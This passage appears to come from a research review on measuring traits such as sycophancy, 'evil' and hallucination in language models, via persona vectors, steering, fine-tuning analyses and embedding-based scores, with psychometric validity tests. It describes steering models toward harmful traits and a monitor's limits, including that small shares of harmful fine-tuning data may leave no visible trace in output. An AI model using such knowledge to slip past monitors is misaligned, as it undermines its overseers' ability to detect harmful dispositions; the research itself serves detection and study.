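Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the search for trait directions. Their pipeline needs only a trait's name and a description in ordinary language, and they call the directions that it produces persona vectors. They concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and ran further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. *Persona Matters* (2026) and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the same recipe:

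1. The description of the trait becomes a set of opposing instructions. For evil, one instruction calls for malice and the other for kindness. Five differently worded pairs add variety.
2. The model answers 20 questions under these instructions. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades each reply from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence. The pipeline discards replies that score below 50 on either.
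4. For each remaining reply, the pipeline averages the activations at one layer over the reply's tokens.
5. The mean for the trait replies minus the mean for the opposite replies is the persona vector.

The last step is the ordinary difference in means. The main changes from the 2023 procedure are that the model writes its own contrastive texts and a judge checks them. The check matters because replies that ignore their instructions bring the two means closer together. The method also doesn't work if the model refuses to write evil replies, because there are then none to average.

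The choice of judge made little difference. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new vectors had cosines of at least 0.93 with the originals. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 91 per cent of comparisons, but each comparison paired a reply graded below 20 with one graded above 70. This agreement confirms that the judge recognises extremes, but it does not test the judge's grades in the middle of the scale.

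The kind of text made a larger difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived three vectors for "evil", one each from continuations of a character description, dialogues and short stories. The vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, although steering with any of them made the model's text more evil on average. They also brought out different forms of evil. For example, steering with the dialogue vector produced very little sadism. The pipeline therefore finds a direction for a trait as expressed in certain texts, and other texts may give a different direction.

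### Monitoring, steering and fine-tuning

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of the same work, describes a monitoring experiment with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompts ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The researchers projected the model's activations onto the persona vector before it began its reply. They could predict the behaviour from the projection, which was higher for prompts that led to evil, sycophantic or invented replies.

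*Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a similar test in which a language model wrote system prompts at five levels of each trait. The score was linearly related to the level, which supports using the projection as a scale, at least when the prompt states the trait openly. Gradual drift during a long conversation, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for monitoring, gives fewer explicit clues.

Steering produced the expected changes. Adding the evil vector made the models write about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. In *PERSONA* (2026), a follow-up on human personality traits, the model's questionnaire scores changed almost linearly with steering strength for every vector except "dependable". *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also records a more concrete outcome, what the steered model does, such as how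 much money it shares, alongside the projection and a judge's rating.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller dataset, can change traits that do not appear in the dataset. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for instance, made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Chen and colleagues built a range of such datasets and found that changes in a trait after fine-tuning correlated strongly with shifts in the model's activations along that trait's persona vector.

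Trait vectors could also reduce the changes caused by fine-tuning. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model's activations weakened the trait but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning limited the change with little or no loss on MMLU. Anthropic's explanation is that the added vector already supplies the shift that the weights would otherwise learn from the data.

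A shift in activations after fine-tuning can have two causes, because the new model writes different replies and also processes any given reply differently. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the two. If a(M, T) is the average activation when model M reads text T, B is the original model and F the fine-tuned one, then

a(F, T_F) − a(B, T_B) = [a(B, T_F) − a(B, T_B)] + [a(F, T_F) − a(B, T_F)]

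The first bracket measures the effect of changing the text alone, and the second measures the effect of changing only the model that reads it. For one fine-tuned model, the shift along a direction for assistant-like behaviour was about −0.06 standard deviations when the original model read the text, but about −0.63 when the fine-tuned model read it. Investigators comparing documents should therefore use one unchanged model to read them all.

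### Scoring documents with a language model

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to score training data before any training took place. A language model that normally writes text serves here as a reader. It processes a prompt and the dataset's reply to it without generating anything, and the method averages its activations over the reply's tokens and projects the average onto the persona vector. The model then writes its own reply to the same prompt, and the method scores that reply in the same way. The projection difference of a dataset with n examples is

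ΔP = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(pᵢ, rᵢ) − h(pᵢ, r′ᵢ)] · v

where pᵢ is a prompt, rᵢ the dataset's reply, r′ᵢ the model's own reply, h the average activation over a reply's tokens, and v the persona vector scaled to length one.

Subtracting the score of the model's own reply can change which examples rank highest. Suppose one reply in the dataset scores 2.1 for sycophancy, and the model's own reply to the same prompt scores 1.9. A second reply scores 1.5, and the model's own reply to that prompt scores 0.3. The first reply has the higher trait score, but its projection difference is 0.2, compared with 1.2 for the second. Training on the first reply would teach the model little that it does not already do. The subtraction should also remove some of the prompt's influence on the score, including that of its subject.

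Across the datasets that Chen and colleagues built, the projection difference predicted how strongly a model would show each trait after fine-tuning. They then applied this measure to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. They fine-tuned models on the samples with the highest projection differences, the samples with the lowest, and random samples. Compared with training on random samples, training on the high-difference samples strengthened the trait, and training on the low-difference samples typically weakened it. The pattern persisted after a language model filtered out samples that openly showed the trait.

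*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern in a larger, 14-billion-parameter model. Training examples that caused a larger shift along the evil vector led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning, and examples written in an evil character caused larger shifts than examples of incorrect advice.

Some samples the method flagged did not look problematic to people or to a language-model judge. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high on the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions promoted hallucination. The direction may detect a trait that readers miss, or it may respond to something that often accompanies the trait, such as a romantic subject. The fine-tuning results do not settle this, because they validate the score only as a predictor of what training on a text will do. Checking whether the score also measures how sycophantic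 the text itself is would require human ratings of the texts.

### Big Five scores from 406 fictional characters

Persona vectors come from two opposing groups of texts. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, instead used graded scores on the Big Five personality dimensions (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. The answers gave each character five scores, and the explanations served as the character's description.

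Frising and Balcells then gave the model each description, instructed it to respond consistently with it, and asked ten questions on other matters, such as a difficult decision or the primary colours. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score and used linear regression to predict the score from the average. Each score is the total of ten items with five possible answers, so it can take only 41 values. The ten questions therefore give at most 410 averages to fit in thousands of dimensions, and a good fit would prove little.

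The more informative test used adjectives with known positive or negative links to each trait. The directions separated the two groups cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. The five directions were also nearly at right angles to one another, so each trait's score was largely independent of the others. However, the same model supplied the trait scores, the descriptions and the activations. The directions therefore capture how the model represents the Big Five, which may differ from the pattern psychologists find in people.

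Steering was less reliable. In a forced-choice test, the model picked five statements about itself from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Adding more of the best extraversion direction moved its choices steadily, though unevenly, towards the extraverted statements. The effect disappeared when the prompt contained a character description, so a trait direction's influence can depend on the persona the prompt sets. Frising and Balcells saw little effect on open-ended answers, but they judged this by inspection and acknowledge that personality may be hard to see in such answers.

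### Hundreds of traits

Larger inventories show how far trait directions overlap. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and for 240 traits in three language models. The trait vectors varied most along a direction running from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Scores for traits at the same end of this direction all partly measure how much the model resembles its default assistant persona, so a high score for "bitter" may be only weak evidence of bitterness in particular. Frising and Balcells found less overlap when they used regression, possibly because a fitted probe can discount components that several traits share, while a difference in means retains them.

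Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation in its default persona minus the average over the role vectors. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful replies to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, a reply's projection on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn. But the axis does not measure harmfulness itself. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the default persona, yet the model gave more harmful replies as the demon.

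The main components of role space accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations over ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues attribute the rest mostly to content and syntax, so subject matter may distort trait readings inside the model as well as in text embeddings. They also found that a text embedding of a user's message predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis, with R² values (the share of variance explained) of 0.53 to 0.77. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy and philosophy, so differences in topic alone could explain part of this result.

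Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested steering on 53 traits in two open models. Steering easily increased sycophancy, hallucination and exaggeration. The nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were all already strong without steering. Adding their vectors raised them by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other. A trait near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so a small gain is weak evidence against its direction. Subtracting the vectors would be a better test, but the experiment only added them.

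### What steering proves

Steering can show that a direction influences the model's output if other vectors of the same size do not have the same effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with two controls. One was a random direction. The other was a difference in means computed from the same replies after randomly switching the labels of about half of them. They applied the controls at the same layer and strength as the real vectors, for four traits, at five stages of a model's training. Both controls had effects near zero on the judge's scale, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. The sycophancy vector raised sycophancy by up to 42.5 points out of 100, and most of the controls slightly lowered it.

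These controls rule out that any disturbance, or any division of the same replies, would produce the trait, but they cannot show that a vector contains only the trait. If the trait replies were also longer or more emotional than the others, shuffling the labels would remove those differences along with the trait, so the control could not separate them. For example, a vector that mixed flattery with enthusiasm would still pass, because steering with it would increase flattery. If that vector were then used to score text, it would rate an enthusiastic but frank review as partly flattering.

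Two vectors can have the same steering effect but rank texts differently. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the later layers ignore the second. Steering with (1, 0) then has the same effect on the output as steering with (1, 1). But if one text lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 2), the first vector gives them scores of 1 and 0, and the second gives them 1 and 2.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove a general version of this, using the approximation that small changes in activations affect the output linearly. In their experiments, two methods of extracting a vector for the same trait gave directions with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the steered outputs differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. These experiments are weaker evidence than the proof, because two vectors that both have little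 effect would also give similar outputs.

Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference in means as the best probes were. They also used a linear map fitted to neutral text to transfer directions between models. Probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, and steering kept a smaller share of its effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. A researcher who selects a direction for its steering effect may therefore miss one that scores documents better.

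Steering can fail even when a concept is present in a model's activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) identifies such concepts, which are not aligned with the directions that drive the model's next words, so adding a difference-in-means vector has no effect. A probe might still read them.

Steering also does not calibrate the projection score. Even if adding twice as much of a vector doubles the change in a questionnaire score, a document with twice the projection may not show twice the trait. A vector that changes the model's own writing may also give inaccurate readings of text from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear why vectors learned from replies that already show a trait also influence later behaviour, but they suspect that a persona persists over many tokens. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* treats its seven trait directions,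 which follow the recipe of Chen and colleagues, as "operational readouts rather than independent psychological assessments". Its reversed sycophancy direction had an AUROC of only 0.57 at distinguishing advice built around pushback from advice with none.

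## The case for reading traits from document embeddings

The same dot product can score a text from its embedding, and the main argument for doing so is that an investigator needs only the text and an embedder. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews persona vectors and several other monitoring methods that require access to a model's internals. With an embedder, an investigator can use one procedure for replies from a closed commercial model, posts by unknown authors and letters from a century ago.

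This advantage is largest over methods that record the writer's own activations. An open language model can also read text by any author, as Chen and colleagues did when they scored training data with persona vectors. Compared with that approach, an embedder mainly saves effort and computation. Some good embedders have fewer than 300 million parameters, about 1/25 as many as a small chat model, but embedders built from large generative models don't offer this saving.

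Once documents have stored embeddings, scoring them for another trait takes little computation. For a million documents with 4,000-entry embeddings, each trait takes four billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can finish in under a minute. Organisations that already keep embeddings for search can score old documents for traits that nobody had in mind when the embeddings were made. Because the dot product is linear, the average score of a group of documents equals the score of their average embedding. An investigator therefore needs only one stored vector per month to track the average warmth of a company's letters.

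### From word vectors to sentences

The method comes from word embeddings, which give each word a single vector regardless of context. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports the "king" and "queen" example, which suggested that the difference between two words' vectors could itself carry meaning.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used such differences as a scale. It projected occupation names onto the line from "he" to "she" in word vectors trained on Google News. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male or female, and the projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their judgements. The order was similar in a second word embedding,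 trained by a different algorithm on web pages, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

The differences between the words in each pair were not parallel, partly because words have several senses. For example, the verb "grandfather", as in "to grandfather a regulation", has no female counterpart. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the first principal component of ten pair differences as their gender direction. They also found an association with women in a direction built from two sports. On a line from "football" to "softball", "receptionist" was near the softball end, and by their measure gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball".

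Grand, Blank and colleagues tested the idea on 17 features, including size, danger and wealth, in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022). For size, they subtracted each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge", and averaged the nine differences. They then projected the names of things such as animals, cities and professions onto the resulting lines and compared their order with ratings from 25 people per test.

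Over 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation was 0.47. The correlations ranged from 0.94 for the gender of first names to −0.15 for the cost of cities. Disagreement among the raters explains little of this variation, because the ratings were highly reliable in most tests. The method can work very well for one property and fail for another, so success with sentiment is only weak evidence that a direction for flattery would work.

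Two of their results bear on how to build a trait direction. When Grand and colleagues projected onto only one end of a scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation dropped to 0.06. Similarity to a flattering example may also be a poor measure of flattery without a contrasting group to subtract. The 2018 preprint, *Semantic projection*, shows how much the choice of words matters. A line from one pair of antonyms had an average cosine of only 0.533 with the average of the other eight lines for the same feature, an angle of about 58 degrees.

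Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, moved from words to sentences. They put positive, neutral and negative actions into several questions each, such as "Should I lie?". They embedded the questions with Sentence-BERT, which pools BERT's token vectors into one vector per sentence, and averaged the embeddings for each action. They called the first principal component of these averages the "moral direction". Scores along it correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students, and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online.

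A sentence embedding can reflect context that a single word's vector misses. On the moral direction, "killing people" scored −1 and "killing time" scored 0.4. In 84 per cent of 966 pairs of similar statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, the more acceptable statement scored higher. But some scores were far from people's answers. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as "stealing", while the online participants' answers put it at 0.8.

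The result also depended on the embedder and the chosen actions. The first component explained 26 per cent of the variance in Sentence-BERT. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first two components explained 12 and 8 per cent, and Schramowski and colleagues found no clear single direction. Randomly chosen verbs gave directions with moderate correlations at best, even in Sentence-BERT.

### The wellbeing study of 2023

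Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, asked whether an embedder's main direction of variation could rank situations by how pleasant they are. They used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements by crowd workers. This part contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums. Their best-known result comes from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI embedder based on GPT-3 that produces 1,536-entry vectors.

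For each pair, Freire and colleagues subtracted one embedding from the other, then took the first principal component of the differences. They used the labels only to decide which end of this direction was pleasant and where to put the threshold. With this single direction, they identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6 per cent after fine-tuning on the full training set. When they computed the component from single scenarios instead of differences, the best accuracy was 68.4 per cent.

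The follow-up paper, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024), reports a different figure for single scenarios, 73.9 per cent for the same embedder with no added prompt, and does not explain the change. Pairs still did slightly better on average, but Freire, Tan and colleagues express low confidence in this advantage. The accuracy of about 74 per cent is therefore better established than the benefit of using pairs.

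In the 2023 post, accuracy levelled off at 10 to 50 components, and using 100 or more did not help. The 2024 paper's best result, 81.8 per cent, used 300. Freire and colleagues combined the components with logistic regression, which is linear, so the combination is one direction in the original space. These findings therefore do not show that pleasantness needs many directions. With more components, the regression can use the labels to find a better direction than the one along which the texts vary most.

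Finding the first component requires no labels, but the way the pairs were written is a form of supervision, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge. The pairs in ETHICS differ mainly in pleasantness, so the differences between their embeddings should vary mainly in pleasantness too. In an ordinary collection of documents, the first component would more likely reflect subject matter.

### The sentiment study of 2025

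*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* gives the fullest test of a difference in means on text embeddings. Its method, Concept Vector Projection, is the sentiment method described earlier. The corpus, Fiction4, contains 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Ernest Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. At least two people rated each sentence from 1 to 9.

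The researchers counted sentences with an average rating of 7 or more as positive and those with 3 or less as negative. They learned the direction from 40 per cent of these sentences, 204 positive and 168 negative, and tested it on the rest and all the neutral ones. The embedder, paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2, has 278 million parameters, averages its token vectors, and was trained in a contrastive style to place similar sentences close together.

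The sentences were not matched pairs, so the method assumes that everything except sentiment averages out. This is true of subjects that occur equally often in both groups but not of subjects that go with one sentiment, such as funerals. Some random noise also remains. The earlier derivation suggests that if two sentences in the same group have an average cosine of 0.1 and the true group means are 0.2 apart, the learned direction would have a cosine of about 0.90 with the true one.

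On the test sentences, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings. The best sentiment classifier reached 0.60, and two tools that add up word scores reached 0.49 and 0.50. The researchers then applied the same direction to EmoBank, a collection of 8,870 mostly non-literary English sentences with ten ratings each. The table gives the rank correlations by genre, with the best competing tool chosen separately for each row.

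| Genre | Trait direction | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction4: hymns | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Fiction4: fairy tales | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Fiction4: prose | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fiction4: poetry | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Fiction4: all | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| EmoBank: letters | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| EmoBank: blogs | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| EmoBank: newspapers | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| EmoBank: essays | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| EmoBank: fiction | 0.64 | 0.57 |
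| EmoBank: travel guides | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| EmoBank: all | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The direction was learned from 372 literary sentences and, as expected, did best on literature. A classifier for 19th-century Danish novels beat it on Andersen's fairy tales, and general classifiers beat it on letters, blogs and essays. Its overall lead fell from 0.06 on Fiction4 to 0.02 on EmoBank, so part of its lead on Fiction4 probably came from learning on sentences from the same texts and raters. It was still competitive on modern newspapers and travel guides, which is good evidence that it captures more than the subject matter of the three authors and the hymnbooks it was learned from. A follow-up, *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026), examines how well such directions transfer between corpora.

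The comparison put the classifiers at a disadvantage. They label a sentence positive, neutral or negative and give a confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers turned a positive label with confidence 0.67 into +0.67 and a negative one into −0.67, but scored every sentence labelled neutral 0, so mildly cheerful and mildly gloomy sentences with that label tied. Subtracting the probability of "negative" from that of "positive" would have given a continuous score from the same classifiers and might have narrowed the difference.

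The direction's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the average of several raters, slightly higher than the raters' correlation of 0.63 with one another. An average is less noisy than any one rater, so the higher figure does not show that the direction is more accurate than a person. The direction matched or exceeded the raters' agreement on prose and poetry but not on hymns or fairy tales.

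Scores from different genres may not be comparable. The rank correlation was 0.62 for prose and 0.70 for poetry, but only 0.60 for the two English genres together. This can happen when the zero point differs between genres, so that a poem and a prose passage with the same score differ in sentiment. If so, a researcher would need to adjust for genre before ranking a mixed collection.

### What changes between activations and embeddings

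The sentiment and wellbeing results show that a direction in embeddings can work, but methods developed for activations do not carry over unchanged.

| | Activations | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The investigator chooses, often from the middle | Fixed, usually the last |
| Unit | Each token | The whole document |
| Training | Prediction of the next word, then often chat training | Further training on similarity |
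| Length of vector | Varies | Often normalised to one |
| Instructions | Any prompt | Only where the embedder supports them |
| Steering | Possible in the same model | Impossible through the embedding |

Pooling suits some traits better than others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used embeddings to check a language-model judge by measuring how similar steered replies were to well-behaved ones. For dishonesty, it matched individual sentences, because one sentence can be false while its neighbours are true. For compassion, which builds up over a reply, it compared embeddings of whole replies. Likewise, an investigator using a trait direction to find a single flattering remark in a long report should embed the sentences separately and use the highest score, although each sentence then loses its context.

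Pooling a model's activations over a text can preserve information about personality. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) averaged a chat model's activations at layer 20 over quotations from each of 256 characters, and compared the averages with 385 trait directions. The resulting profiles matched human ratings of the characters more closely than they did under any of 10,000 random shuffles of the trait labels. These averages resemble document embeddings in being pooled over text, but they came from a middle layer of a model without similarity training.

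Similarity training makes a trait harder to learn even when the trait remains readable. Suppose that before training, flattering and plain texts differ by 1 along the trait direction, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. If training shrinks both numbers to a fifth, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC on the true direction stays at 0.92. But if subject matter varies as much as before, finding that direction equally well from the difference in means takes 25 times as many pairs, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the groups. If the standard deviation instead shrinks only to 0.2, information is lost as well, and the AUROC falls to 0.76.

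Instructions don't reliably make up for this. Zou and colleagues improved their readings by asking the model about the concept. Freire and colleagues tried similar wording with embedders, such as "How pleasant is the following scenario?" The wording made a substantial difference, but a prompt that helped one model could hurt another. The 2024 paper highlights text-embedding-ada-002's result with the bare scenario. An embedder that wasn't trained on instructions may treat the question as more text to summarise. Some newer embedders are trained on them, so an investigator should compare results with and without an instruction.

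The greatest loss is steering, the causal test that supporters of representation engineering value most. An embedding score can still influence a text from outside the model that writes it. Schramowski and colleagues had GPT-2 propose candidates for each next word, scored the whole text so far with each candidate added, and removed candidates that scored below a threshold, always keeping at least five. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in ten attempts for 71 per cent of toxic prompts with the filter off, and for 31 per cent with the threshold at zero.

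This filter selects from candidate words that GPT-2 has already produced, so its success shows that the moral score is related to toxicity but not that GPT-2 uses the same direction. A developer who can't see a closed model's internals or candidate words could still request several finished replies and keep the one with the lowest flattery score, but would have to discard the rest.

### What embedders built from generative models retain

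Many current embedders start as generative language models, which gives supporters a reason to expect their embeddings to capture more than subject matter. A generative model has to keep track of tone to predict the next word, since an apology and a sneer continue differently. Training the model further on similarity may make tone matter less to the distance between two texts without removing information about tone from the embeddings. In that case, a dot product with a trait direction could still recover the trait.

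The wellbeing result supports this for one trait and an early embedder of this kind. Text-embedding-ada-002 was not fine-tuned on ETHICS, yet the first principal component of its output ranked about 74 per cent of scenario pairs correctly. The 2023 post attributes this to self-supervised learning, which is training on text without human labels. But OpenAI also trained its embedders contrastively, so the experiment cannot separate what GPT-3 had learned from what the later training added.

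Freire and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the same family. Larger models were never less accurate when 300 components were used, but they sometimes were when only the first was used, notably in the DeBERTa family. A larger model may hold more information about a trait without placing it along the direction in which its embeddings vary most, which is another reason to use labelled examples. The comparisons involve embedders from 2023 or earlier, so they cannot show how much information about traits newer ones retain.

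An embedding depends only on the text, even when the embedder and the model that wrote the text started from the same weights. If one model knowingly gives a false answer and another writes the same text by mistake, the two embeddings are identical. Some changes in a model may also barely affect its text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a monitor called CANARY, whose developer claims that harmful examples leave no visible trace in a model's output when they make up less than 7.5 per cent of its fine-tuning data. If so, an embedder would miss their effect, while a method with access to the model's internals might detect it.

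### Transcripts and training data

Searches of research preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that scores AI transcripts or training data along a trait direction in a text embedder's output. The published cases concern sentiment, wellbeing, moral judgements and, in *CG-Probes*, clinical risk. Using the method to find sycophancy in a chatbot's replies therefore means extrapolating from other traits and other kinds of text.

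The closest work on transcripts is *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), which studies conversations between people and companion chatbots. It embeds every turn with E5, a general-purpose text embedder, and computes the cosine similarity between the average user embedding and the average chatbot embedding. This measures overall similarity, which depends on both subject matter and tone. The study classifies emotions separately, using a classifier with 28 labels.

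For training data, the nearest case is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which looks for the origin of sycophancy in the data used at different stages of training. It scores examples along a sycophancy direction, but in a language model's activations. Its calculations need only a score for each text, so they would work with embeddings too. One subtracts the score of the rejected reply in a preference pair, two answers to the same prompt of which training rewards one, from the score of the chosen reply:

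Δ = s(chosen) − s(rejected)

The difference in sycophancy scores between the preferred reply and the other reply equals the dot product of the trait direction with the difference between their embeddings. Because both replies answer the same prompt, the subtraction removes much of their shared subject matter. A positive average across pairs would mean that the preferred replies score higher for sycophancy on average, though they might also be longer or more enthusiastic.

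*Don't Blame The Preferences* also counts how many examples in a dataset score above the 97.5th percentile of a neutral reference set, because an average can hide a small group of extreme texts. Suppose 5 per cent of a dataset's replies score, on average, three standard deviations above the neutral mean, with the same spread as neutral replies, and the rest are neutral. The dataset's average rises by only 0.15 standard deviations, but the share above the cut-off rises from 2.5 to about 6.6 per cent. Researchers could use an embedder to make this count over millions of stored replies and pick out the highest-scoring ones for people to read.

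## The case for validating a score before calling it a measurement

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, treats a trait score as an indicator, an observable quantity from which researchers infer a property they can't observe directly. On this view, a projection onto a "flattery" direction counts as a measurement of flattery only if it passes tests that a score for something else would fail. The formulas for learning a direction don't provide such a test, because they return a unit vector for almost any two groups of texts. For example, *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* includes a "Coke–Pepsi" direction among its 385 trait directions. This direction gives every text a score, but it is hard to say what the score would mean.

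### Four tests for a trait direction

Reliability is the consistency of repeated measurements. Running the same text through an embedder twice tells an investigator nothing, since the vector will normally be the same. A better test scores the odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences of each text separately and correlates the two halves across texts. Half a text gives a noisier score than a whole one, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full-length score:

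r_full = 2r_half / (1 + r_half)

If scores from the two halves of a text correlate at 0.6, the estimated reliability of the full-text score is 0.75. When measurement errors are random, a score with reliability R can't be expected to correlate above √R with anything else, so an unreliable score will fail the other tests too. A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing, such as average sentence length, which could be very consistent between the halves.

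The other three tests concern validity. A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree strongly with measures of different traits. It has criterion validity if it is related to an outcome that the trait ought to predict.

| Property | Test of a flattery direction | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Correlate the scores of odd and even sentences | The halves disagree |
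| Convergent validity | Compare scores with human ratings of flattery in new texts | The correlation is weak |
| Discriminant validity | Compare scores with ratings of warmth and enthusiasm, and with length | Scores follow these as closely as they follow flattery |
| Criterion validity | Predict whether a chatbot will drop a correct answer when a user objects | Scores predict no better than simpler measures |

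Convergent validity is the easiest to demonstrate, but it can be misleading without a discriminant test. Suppose human ratings of flattery and enthusiasm correlate at 0.5, and a direction responds only to enthusiasm, with a correlation of 0.8. Its scores will then correlate with flattery at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which looks like modest success. The partial correlation, which holds enthusiasm constant, exposes the problem:

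(r_SF − r_SE r_FE) / √((1 − r_SE²)(1 − r_FE²)) = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √(0.36 × 0.75) = 0

Here S is the score, F is flattery and E is enthusiasm. Related traits can be correlated and still pass a discriminant test, provided their scores correlate about as strongly as independent ratings of the traits do.

### Early evidence from survey questions

Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, applied this framework to text embeddings. They generated 5,436 survey questions from templates, so that many pairs differed in only one respect. They expected a question about the state of health services to be closer to the same question about medical services than to one about religious services. Two Sentence-BERT embedders and the Universal Sentence Encoder passed this test in 95 to 98 per cent of cases. Averaged word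 vectors and the original BERT, which had no similarity training, did not pass consistently.

A second comparison tested whether the embeddings reflect meaning more than wording. A question's embedding should be closer to the embedding of a rewording than to that of a question with the same wording but a different subject. The same three embedders passed in 87 to 99 per cent of cases.

Fang and colleagues also tested content validity, the degree to which a measure covers all relevant aspects of a construct. Linear probes identified specific subjects much better from embeddings than from random vectors. However, no embedder did better than random vectors at identifying the kind of judgement a question asked for, such as a feeling or an expectation. Embeddings also helped predict how 2,204 British respondents would answer unfamiliar questions. The best correlation between predicted and actual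 answers was 0.41, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 when random vectors or word counts replaced the embeddings.

These results support the embeddings' validity mainly as representations of subject matter. The tests compared whole embeddings or used them to predict categories and survey answers, and none checked a graded score along a single trait direction. But the results do show that validity depends on the embedder, and that an embedder can pass one test and fail another.

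### Agreement with questionnaires and raters

*Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) tested trait directions against clinical questionnaires. It used 247 observations from 145 people, mostly from the United Kingdom, many of whom took part again two weeks later. Participants answered questions about whether they had been depressed or worried during the previous two weeks. Depending on the format, they chose words from a list, wrote their own words or phrases, or wrote a paragraph.

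Each direction was the difference between the mean embeddings of two sets of anchors, the texts that define the ends of a scale. Some directions used single words as anchors, such as "happy" and "sad" for depression or "calm" and "anxious" for worry. Others used complete questionnaire items, such as "I felt happy" and "I felt depressed". All the embeddings came from a Sentence-BERT model, and no participant's questionnaire score was used to build the directions.

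The table compares word anchors with items from two questionnaires, the CES-D for depression and Zung's anxiety scale for worry. The correlations are with two other questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression and the Penn State Worry Questionnaire.

| Response format | Depression: words | Depression: CES-D items | Worry: words | Worry: Zung items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from a list | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
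| Own phrases | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Own words | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Paragraph, embedded whole | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Paragraph, most extreme sentence | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Paragraph, average of sentences | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

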